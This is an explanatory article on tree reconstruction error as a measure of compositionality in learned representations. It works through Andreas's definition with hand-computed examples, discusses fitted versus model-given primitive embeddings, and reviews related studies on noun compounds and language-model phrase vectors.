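# Tree reconstruction error as a measure of compositionality in learned representations

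## What it means for a representation to be compositional

Tree reconstruction error (TRE) measures how closely a machine-learning model's encodings of its inputs can be rebuilt from a small set of reusable parts. Encodings are compositional when the encoding of a whole follows from the encodings of its parts, and a low TRE means that a model's encodings come close to this. *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019) introduced TRE for models whose inputs have a known structure, such as coloured shapes or two-word phrases. Researchers had mostly checked for compositionality by inspecting encodings by hand or building a test for one particular task, and Andreas wanted a standard procedure that a computer could run.

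### Representations of a small world

A neural network that receives a picture of a blue circle turns the pixels into a vector, a list of numbers that its later stages work from. This vector is the network's *representation* of the picture. Training adjusts the network until its representations are useful for some task, but nobody labels the individual numbers.

A representation can also be a string of symbols. Much of the research on such strings goes back to the philosopher David Lewis's signalling game, according to *Emergent Language*, a survey of 181 publications (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024). In this game, a speaker describes an object and a listener has to pick it out from several. When both players are neural networks rewarded for success, they develop their own code, and each message is the speaker's representation of an object.

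If every object has a colour and a shape, a network might encode a blue circle as (3, 1), a blue square as (3, 4), a red circle as (1, 1) and a red square as (1, 4). Changing a circle into a square adds 3 to the second number, whatever the colour. Each representation is therefore the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, with (3, 0) for blue, (1, 0) for red, (0, 1) for circle and (0, 4) for square.

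For messages, Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020), in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, wrote a set of artificial codes on which to try out measures of compositionality. Three of them look like this:

| Object | One letter per part | Order-sensitive | Holistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue circle | hi | da | hj |
| blue square | hf | dd | ia |
| red circle | bi | ba | bf |
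| red square | bf | bd | db |

In the first code, h stands for blue, b for red, i for circle and f for square. The order-sensitive code uses the same letters for colours and shapes, so d means blue in first position and square in second. For the holistic code, Korbak and colleagues drew a separate pair of letters at random for each object, so only the pair as a whole has a meaning.

### The principle and Montague's equation

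The principle of compositionality comes from logic and the study of language, with forerunners in Gottlob Frege's nineteenth-century work. Partee (2007), in *Compositionality and coercion in semantics*, first states it in its simplest form: "The meaning of a whole is a function of the meanings of its parts." She then adds that the meaning also depends on how syntax combines the parts. Syntax matters because "a red circle above a blue square" and "a blue circle above a red square" contain the same words but describe different scenes.

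The usual argument for the principle of compositionality rests on two observations about speakers. People understand sentences they have never met before (productivity), and someone who understands "the dog is asleep" and "the cat is awake" can generally also understand "the dog is awake" (systematicity). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) presents this argument as an inference to the best explanation, not a proof. The principle can also apply to things other than sentences. A no-left-turn sign, for example, divides into a red ring, a slash and an arrow, each of which appears in other signs with much the same meaning. We can ask whether road signs, maps or vectors are compositional once we have decided what counts as a part.

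In 1970 the logician Richard Montague gave the principle a mathematical form. He treated compositionality as a homomorphism, a map that preserves structure. For a whole with two parts, in notation close to the one that Andreas uses, it reads:

f(x) = f(a) * f(b)

Here x is an input, such as a picture of a blue circle, and a and b are its two parts. The model f maps an input to its representation. The star is the *composition function*, which takes two representations and returns one. Encoding x must give the same result as encoding a and b separately and then combining their representations with the star. This must hold for every x, with the same f and the same star.

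Montague had sentences in mind, such as "Caesar conquered Gaul". Here a is the name and b is the verb phrase; f(a) is the man Caesar, f(b) can be the set of people who conquered Gaul, and the star is an operation that checks whether the man belongs to the set. In the shapes example, the star can be addition for the vectors or joining strings for the messages. The order-sensitive code also satisfies the definition, since joining d to a gives a different string from joining a to d. The holistic code does not satisfy it, because its messages for blue circle and blue square, hj and ia, share no letter that could stand for blue.

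Applying the equation requires a *derivation* for each input, which is Andreas's term for a tree that shows the input's parts and how they group together. The derivation of a blue circle is ⟨blue, circle⟩, and that of a scene with two objects might be ⟨⟨red, circle⟩, ⟨blue, square⟩⟩. The parts that are not divided further, here the colours and shapes, are the *primitives*. The evaluator, not the model, supplies the derivations.

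### From an equation to a degree

Semanticists can write down a dictionary of word meanings and a grammar for a language, then check whether together they give sentences the right meanings. Andreas saw two difficulties in doing the same for a neural network.

The right-hand side of the equation contains f(a) and f(b), in this case the representations of "blue" and "circle". These are not given, and a network that receives only whole objects never produces them, since no picture shows blue without a shape or a circle without a colour.

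Real codes also have irregularities. Andreas illustrates this with an invented code in which xx seems to stand for blue, aa for square and bb for triangle, but no choice of strings for the parts reproduces every message. This code fails the exact equation just as the holistic one does, so a yes-or-no test misses the regularity that any reader of the messages would notice.

"Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning" treats the dictionary entries, which are the representations of the basic parts, as unknowns and searches for the ones that best rebuild the real representations. The distance that remains between a rebuilt representation and the real one can serve as a score, and its average over a dataset is the tree reconstruction error.

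Suppose that the network above places the red square at (1.2, 3.7) instead of (1, 4). No set of part vectors fits all four objects exactly. The old vectors still fit three of them and miss the fourth by about 0.36, so the average error over the four objects is 0.09. Suppose instead that the red circle and the red square trade places in the original encoding, so that changing a circle into a square moves a blue object one way and a red object the other. Then even the best part vectors leave an average error of 1.5. A yes-or-no test of compositionality would reject both networks, although the first is nearly additive and the second is far from it.

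### Parts in the inputs, parts in the representations, and behaviour

Three separate questions are easy to confuse: whether the inputs have parts, whether the representations reflect those parts, and whether the model handles new combinations of them.

The evaluator decides how the inputs divide into parts before considering the network. The principle of compositionality does not settle what the parts are, as Nefdt and Potts point out in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. One linguist may treat "sleeps" as a single unit, another as "sleep" plus the present tense. Likewise, a coloured shape can be divided into colour and shape, or into hue, brightness and outline. The existence of such an analysis gives no information about the network. All three codes in the table describe the same objects, with the same colours and shapes, but one does not reflect the division at all.

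Tree reconstruction error (TRE) measures how compositional representations are, relative to the evaluator's chosen division of the inputs into parts. Nefdt and Potts distinguish a system whose states an analyst can describe in compositional terms from one that computes by combining parts. A low error is direct evidence only that the compositional description fits.

Whether a model's representations are compositional is a separate question from how the model behaves on new combinations. A listener trained on blue circles, blue squares and red circles may or may not identify its first red square. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, argue that researchers regularly confuse the two questions. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that minds need systematic representations, but most benchmarks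 presented as taking up their challenge test only a model's outputs.

A model may perform well only because the test is easy. SCAN, one of the best-known benchmarks, consists of 20,910 commands in an invented language of 13 words, which a model has to translate into sequences of actions. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who made SCAN, chose the test commands at random in one version. Vegner and colleagues cite Lake and Baroni's observation that, even with 98% of the training set withheld, test commands without an "and" still appeared in the training data about eight times on average. So a high score on that version is weak evidence of anything systematic inside the model.

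Bad behaviour is also an unreliable guide to a network's representations, because they may be well ordered even if a later component fails to use them. Vegner and colleagues compare this to a child who understands that hidden objects continue to exist but is too distracted to show it. If a model passes a test that really requires systematic behaviour, Fodor and Pylyshyn would conclude that its representations must be systematic too. That conclusion rests on their theory, which a single clear counterexample would overturn.

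Large language models handle new sentences well, but whether they do so through anything like a compositional semantics was still an open research question in the 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. A behavioural score therefore cannot replace a measure of whether the representations themselves are compositional.

### Two uses of "trivial"

The meaning of "compositionality" has changed as the word spread beyond the philosophy of language. *Understanding “Compositionality” in Research on Language Emergence* (Rorot and Rączaszek-Leonardi, 2023) describes this change as a series of apparently minor shifts. The word "trivial" is more confusing, since papers on compositionality use it both for a simple kind of real structure and for no structure at all.

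The first use comes from the study of meaning. Linguists call a combination like "blue circle" *intersective* because the blue circles are exactly the things in both the set of blue things and the set of circles. If a blue circle is also a toy, it is therefore a blue toy. But a good cook who also climbs need not be a good climber, so no fixed set of good things can be intersected with both the cooks and the climbers to pick out the good ones. Partee applies the same test to a skillful surgeon who plays the violin, and puts "skillful" in the same class as "good". Adjectives in this class have no meaning independent of the noun, though a good cook is still a cook.

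Steinert-Threlkeld, in *Towards the Emergence of Non-trivial Compositionality*, calls a communication system trivially compositional if its complex expressions always combine by intersection, and Korbak and colleagues use the term the same way. In biology, Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025) make a similar distinction between trivial and nontrivial combinations of calls in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*. The University of Zurich's *Bonobos combine calls* illustrates it with the phrases "blond dancer" (trivial) and "bad dancer" (nontrivial).

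"Good cook" follows the principle of compositionality because its meaning depends on "good", on "cook" and on how they combine, although the rule of combination is richer than intersection. Montague treated an adjective as a function that takes one property and returns another. Codes for coloured shapes can work similarly. In one that Korbak and colleagues constructed, the only shapes are boxes and circles, a means blue, x means box, and an exclamation mark before x means "not", so a blue box is ax and a blue circle is a!x. The code is perfectly regular, even though no set of objects could be the meaning of the exclamation mark.

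The other use of "trivial" concerns the evaluator's method. Andreas warns that if every input has its own derivation and the evaluator may pick any composition function whatever, some function will rebuild any code without error, the holistic one included. He calls such solutions trivial, and a better name for them is a *vacuous fit*. Philosophers had met the problem decades earlier. Theo Janssen proved in 1983 that one can make practically any assignment of meanings compositional by replacing the rules of syntax, and Wlodek Zadrozny showed in 1994 that replacing the meanings works as well. An intersective code has real structure of the simplest kind. A vacuous fit is no evidence of structure, however low the error. (Andreas also uses "trivial" for a speaker that sends the same message whatever it sees, which is a different failure again.)

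Intersection can also become vacuous if the evaluator is free to invent the parts. Steinert-Threlkeld proved that any code with fixed-length messages is intersective, provided that the listener always recovers the right object and each letter means the set of objects whose messages have that letter in that position. For example, in the sample of 25 objects that Korbak and colleagues print for the holistic code, the message for a red circle is bf. Messages that begin with b stand for the blue triangle, the green rectangle and the red circle, and messages that end with f stand for the gold circle, the gold ellipse, the gold rectangle and the red circle. Only the red circle is in both sets, as the theorem implies. But "blue triangle, green rectangle or red circle" is not a colour or a shape, so an evaluator who has fixed colours and shapes as the primitives cannot use it as the meaning of b.

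## How tree reconstruction error is defined and computed

After settling on colours and shapes as the primitives, an evaluator must still choose a composition function, denoted by the star, and a distance δ, which measures how far apart two representations are. Andreas requires δ to be zero for identical representations and positive for all others. The computation then has four steps.

1. Give each primitive d a vector η_d, with as many numbers in it as the model's representations have. These vectors are the primitive embeddings, and at this stage they can take any values.
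2. Build a reconstruction f̂ of every input by working upwards through its derivation. For a primitive, f̂(d) = η_d. For everything else, f̂(⟨d, d′⟩) = f̂(d) * f̂(d′).
3. Find the primitive embeddings that minimise the sum of δ(f(x), f̂(D(x))) over all inputs x, where D(x) is the derivation of x.
4. With these embeddings in place, take TRE(x) = δ(f(x), f̂(D(x))) as the item-level error of x, and the average over all inputs as the error of the dataset.

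The model f is fixed, and only the primitive embeddings vary. There are few of them compared with the inputs. Korbak and colleagues, for example, tested their measures on codes for 625 objects, which combine 25 colours with 25 shapes and so need only 50 primitive embeddings. All 25 red objects share one vector for red, so the error is large if the network encodes red differently in each. The composition function ∗ is also the same at every level of the tree. For a scene with the derivation ⟨⟨red, circle⟩, ⟨blue, square⟩⟩, the evaluator applies it to red and circle, to blue and square, and then to the two results.

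Item-level errors are useful for finding exceptions. When Andreas ranked two-word phrases by these errors, "polo shirt" and "research project" were among the most compositional, while "lip service" and "nest egg" were among the least. He fits the embeddings and measures the error on the same inputs, so the score is a training loss.

The meaning of the error depends on the choice of distance. Euclidean (straight-line) distance depends on the scale of the representations. If all of a network's vectors double in length, its error under additive composition doubles too, although their arrangement has not changed. Cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, ignores their lengths. Andreas used it in both of his experiments with vectors. Strictly, it does not meet his requirement that only identical representations have a distance of zero, because the cosine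 distance between (2, 0) and (4, 0) is also zero.

### Four objects worked by hand

Suppose a network represents a red circle as (0, 0), a red square as (0, 2), a blue circle as (2, 0) and a blue square as (2, 2). Let the composition operation ∗ be addition and the distance be Euclidean. If red is (0, 0), blue is (2, 0), circle is (0, 0) and square is (0, 2), the sums match all four representations exactly, so the error is zero.

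If the blue square moves to (2, 6), changing a circle into a square adds 2 to the second number for red objects and 6 for blue ones. No choice of shape vectors can produce both changes. Least squares, the classical fitting method, minimises the sum of the squared distances and leaves every object off by 1. The old vectors still rebuild three objects exactly but miss the blue square by 4.

| Object | Representation | Least-squares reconstruction | Error | Reconstruction from the old vectors | Error |
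|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| red square | (0, 2) | (0, 3) | 1 | (0, 2) | 0 |
| blue circle | (2, 0) | (2, 1) | 1 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| blue square | (2, 6) | (2, 5) | 1 | (2, 2) | 4 |

The average error is 1 either way. Tree reconstruction error adds up unsquared distances, and by that standard the two solutions are equally good. No other solution beats them. To see why, calculate

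red circle − red square − blue circle + blue square.

For any additive reconstruction the result is zero, because each primitive embedding is added once and subtracted once. For the network's actual representations it is (0, 4). The four misses together must account for this difference, so their lengths add up to at least 4.

The four objects can share the total error of 4 in any proportion. For example, all of it falls on the red circle if that object's reconstruction is (0, −4) and the other three are exact. Every best solution therefore has an average error of 1, but the item-level errors depend on which solution the fit reaches. The four representations don't show that the blue square is the object that moved.

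By the same argument, the average error for any network with two colours and two shapes, under addition and Euclidean distance, is a quarter of the length of that combination. For the network in the previous section whose red square is at (1.2, 3.7), the combination is (−0.2, 0.3), which has length 0.36 and gives the error of 0.09.

A larger set of objects can remove the ambiguity. Suppose we add the colour green and the shape triangle, and all nine objects fit an additive pattern except the blue square, which is again 4 away from its place. The unsquared distance then has a single best solution, which leaves all the error on the blue square, for an average of 0.44. (Adding a third shape without a third colour is not enough, because the blue square and the red square can still share the error.) Least squares spreads the error over all nine objects, with about 1.78 for the blue square, 0.89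 for each other blue object and each other square, and 0.44 for each of the remaining four, for an average of 0.79. Fitting by least squares and then reporting the average distance can therefore give a much larger number than Andreas's definition, even though the two agree in the four-object case.

### Main effects and interaction

The least-squares version of this calculation is a two-way analysis of variance. It splits each result into an overall mean, a main effect of the row (here the colour), a main effect of the column (the shape) and an interaction, which is the remainder.

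In the altered example, the mean of the four representations is (1, 2). The two blue objects average (2, 3), so the main effect of blue is (1, 1). The two squares average (1, 4), so the main effect of square is (0, 2). Adding these two effects to the mean gives (2, 5), the least-squares reconstruction of the blue square. The remaining (0, 1) of the blue square's representation is interaction. The squared distances of the four representations from their mean add up to 28. Colour accounts for 8 of this, shape for 16 and interaction for 4, so an additive description captures six-sevenths of the variation.

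*Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) proves that averaging gives the best additive approximation for any number of factors if the dataset contains every combination. The paper studies CLIP, a model that places texts and images in a shared space. It approximates the vector of each phrase, such as "a blue bike", "a green bike" or "a green house", as the sum of an overall mean, a vector for the colour and a vector for the object. The averages can be weighted. For example, "green house" is close to "greenhouse", which has its own meaning, and giving "house" a smaller weight reduces the phrase's influence on the vector for green.

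If some combinations are missing, simple averages no longer give the best fit, and the evaluator has to solve a system of equations. Xue, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Audio Representations Compose Additively?* for recordings that contain several sound sources, such as speech over music. Their matrix S has a row for each combination of sources and a column for each source, with a 1 wherever the combination includes the source. The rows of a second matrix, R, are the network's representations of the combinations. The rows of a third, W, are the unknown source vectors, chosen to make the product SW as close to R as possible. Multiplying R by the pseudoinverse of S, a generalisation of the matrix inverse, gives the least-squares solution for W in a single step. For FSD50K, a collection of clips with 200 sound classes, they used 1,289 combinations.

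They say their method follows Andreas's framework, but it differs from his in two ways besides the squaring. They predict each combination from source vectors fitted on the other combinations, whereas Andreas fits and scores on the same data. They also average the representations of all clips with the same sources before fitting, so differences between two clips of a dog barking in traffic do not count as errors.

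Such differences do count in Andreas's definition. Inputs with the same derivation have the same reconstruction, so if a network places one picture of a blue circle at (2, 0.5) and another at (2, −0.5), no reconstruction can match both, and the two errors average at least 0.5. In one of his experiments, a network sees two pictures that share a visual concept, such as a digit 8 on a black background, and decides whether a third picture shows the same concept. It computes its representation of the concept from the first two pictures, so a different pair can give a different vector for the same derivation. The error in that experiment therefore combines interaction between the attributes with variation between representations of the same concept. Two networks could have the same score, one because its attributes interact and the other because its representations are noisy.

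### The same fit from different part vectors

Go back to the first version of the example, with the blue square at (2, 2). The vectors that rebuilt it exactly are not the only ones that do. Add (1, 1) to both colour vectors and subtract (1, 1) from both shape vectors. Red is then (1, 1), blue (3, 1), circle (−1, −1) and square (−1, 1), and blue plus square is still (2, 2). For any vector c,

(blue + c) + (square − c) = blue + square,

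so a constant can move from all the shapes to all the colours without changing a single reconstruction. Unlike the choice of how four misses share an error of 4, this freedom has no effect on item-level scores. It does affect what anyone can conclude from the embeddings themselves. The fit does not determine where the network "puts" blue. It determines only differences within a factor, such as blue minus red, which is (2, 0) for every c.

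Trager and colleagues show that, for this reason, additive part vectors are never unique, but a centred version is. It has a separate vector for the overall mean, and its colour vectors must sum to zero, as must its shape vectors. These colour and shape vectors are the main effects from the analysis of variance. They depend on the set that the evaluator chose, so the vector for blue generally changes when green is added. The pseudoinverse instead chooses the solution whose vectors have the smallest total squared length. In the example, that solution puts red at (−0.5, 0.5), blue at (1.5, 0.5), circle at (0.5, −0.5) and square at (0.5, 1.5).

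Parts that nearly always occur together cause a related problem. In FSD50K the labels form a hierarchy, in which a bird is also a wild animal and an animal, and the data then contain little information on how to divide a contribution between the three labels. Small changes in the data can produce large changes in the fitted vectors. Xue and colleagues describe ridge regression as a remedy and used it on a second dataset, CHiME-Home. It replaces the pseudoinverse by

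W = (SᵀS + λI)⁻¹SᵀR,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number that keeps the vectors short. The price is a slightly worse fit to the data.

Inputs that consist of a single part remove the freedom to shift a constant c between the colour and shape vectors. Suppose a network that reads text represents the word "blue" alone as well as the phrase "blue square". The derivation of "blue" is a single primitive, so its reconstruction is just the blue vector, with no shape vector to cancel c. Zero error then requires c = (0, 0) if the network places the word at (2, 0), and c = (3, 0) if it places the word at (5, 0). The first single-part input can therefore determine c without testing the fit.

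A second single-word input tests whether the same c fits both words. Suppose the network places "blue" at (5, 0) and "square" at (0, 2). "Blue" requires c = (3, 0), but "square" requires c = (0, 0). The smallest possible total error over the six inputs is then 3, for an average of 0.5, although the four phrases on their own still fit perfectly.

### Gradient descent

Unsquared distances generally have no formula like the pseudoinverse, and Andreas finds the best vectors by gradient descent. The procedure starts with arbitrary primitive embeddings and uses them to rebuild every input. For each number in each embedding, it then calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the summed distance, and by how much. It moves all the numbers a small step in the direction that lowers the sum, and repeats the process until the sum stops falling. This requires a distance and a composition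 function that change smoothly, at least almost everywhere.

Squared and unsquared distances treat an exception so differently because of how hard it pulls on the vectors at each step. Suppose that the blue square lies at (2, 6) and its current reconstruction at (2, 2). Under Euclidean distance, this object pulls the vectors for blue and for square upwards with a force of 1, and the force would be the same if the reconstruction were at (2, 5). Under squared distance, the pull is four times as strong at (2, 2) as at (2, 5). In the nine-object example, the other blue objects and the other squares together hold the vectors in place against the constant pull of a single exception, but a pull that grows with distance moves them.

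With addition and Euclidean distance, the sum is a convex function of the embeddings. Every local minimum is therefore a global minimum, so a careful run of gradient descent reaches the same average error from any starting point. The starting point can still affect which of several equally good solutions the run reaches, and therefore the errors on individual items. Cosine distance and composition functions with their own fitted parameters can both break convexity, and a run may then get stuck in a poor solution. The measured error is then too high, which makes the network look less compositional than it is. A simple check is to repeat the fit from several random starting points and keep the lowest error.

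Andreas's paper gives no step size or stopping rule for these fits. The code released with it includes a solver based on stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a sample of the inputs. In their own implementation, Korbak and colleagues drew random starting vectors from a normal distribution and ran Adam (a widely used variant of gradient descent) for 1,000 passes through the data, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a small penalty on large values. Their results varied negligibly across five runs with different random seeds and stayed stable when they changed the learning rate, the penalty and the number of passes.

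### Messages as grids of numbers

Gradient descent does not work on letters because there are no values between an h and an i. Trying every string is also impractical, because the messages Andreas used, four symbols from an alphabet of 16, allow 65,536 strings for each primitive. He therefore uses a relaxation, which replaces the discrete problem with a continuous one that contains it.

Each message is represented as a grid with one row per position and one column per letter of the alphabet. Each row has a 1 in the column of the letter at that position and 0 everywhere else. The primitive embeddings are grids of the same shape, but their entries can be any numbers, so the first row of an embedding could have 0.5 in the h column and 0.5 in the j column. The distance between two grids is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. A wrong letter adds 2 to the distance, 1 for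 the missing letter and 1 for the letter in its place, so two four-letter messages that differ at every position are 8 apart.

Addition would not work as the composition function here. Andreas's messages describe two objects, and red + circle + blue + square is the same sum whether the scene shows a red circle and a blue square or a blue circle and a red square. He used linear composition instead,

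θ * θ′ = Aθ + Bθ′,

where θ and θ′ are the grids of the two parts, and A and B are matrices that the evaluator fits together with the primitive embeddings. They can move letters between positions but cannot turn one letter into another.

For example, let b stand for red, i for circle, h for blue and f for square, and let each primitive embedding hold its letter in position 1. Suppose A leaves a letter in position 1 in place and moves a letter from position 3 to position 2, while B moves a letter from position 1 to position 3 and from position 3 to position 4. Composing red with circle puts b in position 1 and i in position 3, and composing blue with square puts h in position 1 and f in position 3. Composing these two objects then gives bihf, because A moves b and i to positions 1 and 2, and B moves h and f to positions 3 and 4. For a blue circle and a red square, the same matrices give hibf.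 If the network's message for the first scene were bihi, the item-level error with these vectors would be 2.

The relaxed problem allows every solution that uses whole letters and many others, so its minimum is equal to or lower than the minimum for true strings. A low error therefore does not guarantee that one could write a dictionary of strings for the primitives.

Korbak and colleagues relaxed the problem in another way. They join the rows of the grid into one long vector and let A and B act on all of it, so their matrices can also exchange letters. For messages of the size that Andreas used, each matrix would have 4,096 entries instead of 16. Their distance is cross-entropy, which treats the reconstruction as scores for the possible letters at each position and takes the negative logarithm of the probability that these scores give to the correct letter. This probability never quite reaches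 1, so even a perfectly regular code has a small positive error. Tree reconstruction errors from the two implementations are therefore on different scales and cannot be meaningfully compared.

### Zero error and Montague's equation

In Remark 1, Andreas shows that TRE(x) is zero for every input x if and only if Montague's equation, f(x) = f(a) * f(b), holds for all inputs x, a and b such that the derivation of x joins those of a and b.

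Suppose first that the equation holds, and let the embedding of each primitive be the model's own representation of it, so that the vector for blue is f(blue). Single-part inputs then have no error. The reconstruction of an input x with two primitive parts, a and b, is f(a) * f(b), which equals f(x) by assumption. For larger inputs, the same step applies at each level of the tree. All distances are therefore zero, and since distances can't be negative, no other embeddings can give a lower error.

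For the other direction, suppose that every error is zero. Only identical representations have distance zero, so f(x) and its reconstruction are the same for every input, and

f(x) = f̂(⟨D(a), D(b)⟩) = f̂(D(a)) * f̂(D(b)) = f(a) * f(b).

The middle equality is the definition of the reconstruction. The last one holds because the errors of a and b are also zero.

Both directions require the parts themselves to be inputs. *Modular Representations*, a set of MIT course slides on Andreas's paper, points out that the exact condition assumes a model that can represent primitives. If the data contain only whole objects, there is no f(a) or f(b), so the condition holds by default for every network. The network with its blue square at (2, 6) then meets the condition but has an error of 1, so the Remark as worded fails for such data.

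Zero error on whole objects shows only that suitable part vectors exist. The text network that places "blue" at (5, 0) and "square" at (0, 2) has zero error on its four phrases, even though its vectors for these two words add up to (5, 2) and it places "blue square" at (2, 2). This mismatch matters to an evaluator who wants to know whether the network builds phrases from its own word representations, but not to one who only wants to know whether the phrases are arranged regularly. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) uses "tree reconstruction error" for a variant that takes the vectors of both parts from the model and fits only the composition function.

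None of Andreas's experiments satisfies all the conditions of Remark 1. The visual concepts include single attributes, and the phrase data include single words, but he used cosine distance for both. With cosine distance, an error of zero would show only that each phrase vector points in the same direction as some positively weighted sum of its word vectors. For the messages he used a distance that meets his requirement, but every input is a pair of objects, so no single object or attribute occurs alone.

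Zero error can be a demanding condition even when no input consists of a single part. For additive composition, Trager and colleagues prove that part vectors giving zero error exist exactly when the difference between two representations does not depend on the parts the two inputs share. For example, changing a circle into a square must shift the representation by the same vector for every colour. This condition also limits the number of dimensions the representations span. With 25 colours and 25 shapes, the 625 representations of a perfectly additive network span at most 49 dimensions, however long each vector is.

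## Primitive embeddings fitted freely or taken from the model

Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about whether the same network is compositional, depending on whether they fit the part vectors, as Andreas does, or take them from the model, as Liu and Neubig do in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*.

When the part vectors are fitted freely, a low error means that some set of part vectors can predict the network's vector for the whole, but when they are taken from the network, it means that the network's own part vectors are enough to do so. Liu and Neubig, for example, check how well a language model's vectors for "green eggs" and "and ham" predict its vector for "green eggs and ham".

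### Zero error with fitted parts, large error with given parts

Suppose a network reads text and represents "red circle" as (0, 0), "red square" as (0, 2), "blue circle" as (4, 0) and "blue square" as (4, 2). Under addition, the fitted part vectors (0, 0) for red, (4, 0) for blue, (0, 0) for circle and (0, 2) for square reproduce all four phrase vectors exactly, so the error with fitted parts is zero.

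The network learned only from two-word phrases, so nothing in its training required it to distinguish colour words in isolation, and it places both "red" and "blue" at (1, 1). A composition function that uses the network's own word vectors therefore receives the same input for "red circle" and "blue circle" and must return the same output for both. These two phrases lie 4 apart, so their errors add up to at least 4. The same is true of the two squares, so the average error with the network's own word vectors is at least 2, however flexible the composition function is.

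With two-part inputs, fitted primitive embeddings never give a higher reconstruction error than the network's own vectors, if the distance and the family of composition functions stay the same. This is because Andreas's search includes the network's own vectors among its candidates.

For larger trees this guarantee fails. Suppose other phrases fix the vectors for "hot", "dog" and "stand" at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 0). The network places "hot dog" at (1, 5), far from the sum (1, 1), because a hot dog is not a dog. It places "hot dog stand" at (3, 5), which is its vector for "hot dog" plus its vector for "stand". With given parts, only "hot dog" has an error. Andreas's definition rebuilds everything from the primitives, so it reconstructs "hot dog stand" as (3, 1), and both phrases have an error of 4. Using given parts treats only "hot dog" as an exception, as a linguist would, since a hot dog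 stand is a stand that sells hot dogs.

Fitted embeddings can also make an idiom look compositional when its parts seldom recur. If "gravy" occurs in a dataset only in "gravy train", the fit can set the vector for "gravy" to the phrase's vector minus the vector for "train". The error of "gravy train" is then zero, even though its meaning, an easy source of money, doesn't come from the meanings of "gravy" and "train".

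A fitted vector for blue may be useful even if it differs from the network's vector for the word. *Compositionality with Primitives* (2026) tests this directly in models that represent both images and texts. It extracts vectors for single attributes and objects, then scores test images against each vector separately. This can distinguish vectors that identify blue things from vectors that only help the sums match the full representations.

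### Andreas's noun compounds

Earlier work on phrases took the vectors for a phrase's parts from the model. Salehi, Cook and Baldwin (2015), in *A Word Embedding Approach to Predicting the Compositionality of Multiword Expressions*, describe their work as the first attempt to predict the compositionality of phrases using word embeddings, which are vectors learned from the contexts in which words appear. Researchers usually assumed that a phrase like "couch potato" is more compositional the closer its vector is to the vectors of "couch" and "potato" (Nandakumar, Salehi and Baldwin, 2018, *A Comparative Study of Embedding Models*). To get a vector for the whole phrase, they had to mark every occurrence of it in the training text, and they had to train again for each new list of phrases.

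Andreas likewise took 250 million words of newspaper text and merged every occurrence of a listed noun compound into a single token. He then trained 100-dimensional vectors with FastText, a program that learns by predicting each word from its neighbours, using a five-word window. He treated each individual word as a primitive and each compound as a pair of primitives, combined the primitives' vectors by addition, and measured error by cosine distance.

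The compounds and their compositionality ratings came from Reddy, McCarthy and Manandhar's *An Empirical Study on Compositionality in Compound Nouns*, which collected the ratings from online workers. The scale runs from 0 to 5, with phrases like "gravy train" near the bottom and "graduate student" near the top. Andreas expected phrases with a low item-level error to have high ratings, and found a rank correlation of −0.34 between error and rating. (A rank correlation is −1 when two orderings are exact opposites and 0 when they are unrelated.) "Application form" had one of the lowest errors and "fine line" one of the highest. The error therefore partly matches people's judgments of which phrases are idiomatic, but the agreement is modest.

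He describes this as reproducing the result that Salehi and colleagues obtained with given word vectors. It is not very surprising that switching to fitted vectors changed so little, because his experiment lies between fitting vectors freely and taking them from the model. Single words are inputs too, so the fitted vector for "gravy" must stay close in direction to FastText's own vector for the word. This prevents the empty solution for "gravy train", but it also allows part of a compound's misfit to end up as error on its two words, and the comparison with human ratings leaves that error out.

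Two other factors could explain some of the correlation. Liu and Neubig point out that frequent phrases tend to be rated more compositional in earlier datasets, including Reddy and colleagues'. A rare phrase gives FastText fewer examples to learn from, so its vector is probably noisier and its error larger. Frequency alone could therefore produce a negative correlation. FastText also, by default, builds a word's vector partly from the letter sequences inside it. If Andreas kept that setting, which he does not report, the vector for the merged word "gravy train" shared components with the vectors for "gravy" and "train" before training began.

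### Liu and Neubig's treebank phrases

Liu and Neubig took the embeddings of the parts from the model when they tested 823,000 different phrases from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English texts that linguists have annotated with the grammatical structure of each sentence. They tested the base versions of four early language models: BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2. They took two kinds of representation from each model's last layer, the vector of a single token and the average of all token vectors. The single token is a marker at the start of the text for the first three models and the last token for GPT-2.

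They compared six composition functions. Three have nothing to fit. One adds the two part vectors, one copies the left vector and one copies the right. The linear function multiplies each part vector by a fitted number and adds the results, the affine function also adds a constant, and the last is a small neural network. Unlike Andreas, they fitted on 90 percent of the phrases and measured the error on phrases outside that set.

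By raw cosine similarity, the affine function was the best for almost every representation. With BERT's start marker it gave

green eggs and ham ≈ 12 × (green eggs) + 20 × (and ham) + β,

where each phrase stands for its vector and β is the constant. Under cosine distance, what matters is the ratio of the weights and their size relative to β. The right part counts for more than the left in this formula, and Liu and Neubig report the same tendency across the models.

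The raw similarities are hard to interpret because these models' vectors lie in a narrow cone, so any two phrases look alike. For RoBERTa's start marker, the affine function's predictions had a similarity of 0.9995 to the actual phrase vectors, but copying the left part's vector gave 0.9985. As a control, Liu and Neubig divided each prediction's error by its distance from the vector of a randomly chosen phrase. A ratio of 0 means a perfect prediction, and a ratio of 1 means the prediction is no closer to the right phrase than to a random one.

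| Representation | Addition | Copy left part | Copy right part | Affine | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, start marker | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| RoBERTa, start marker | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| DeBERTa, start marker | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| BERT, average | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| RoBERTa, average | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
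| DeBERTa, average | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
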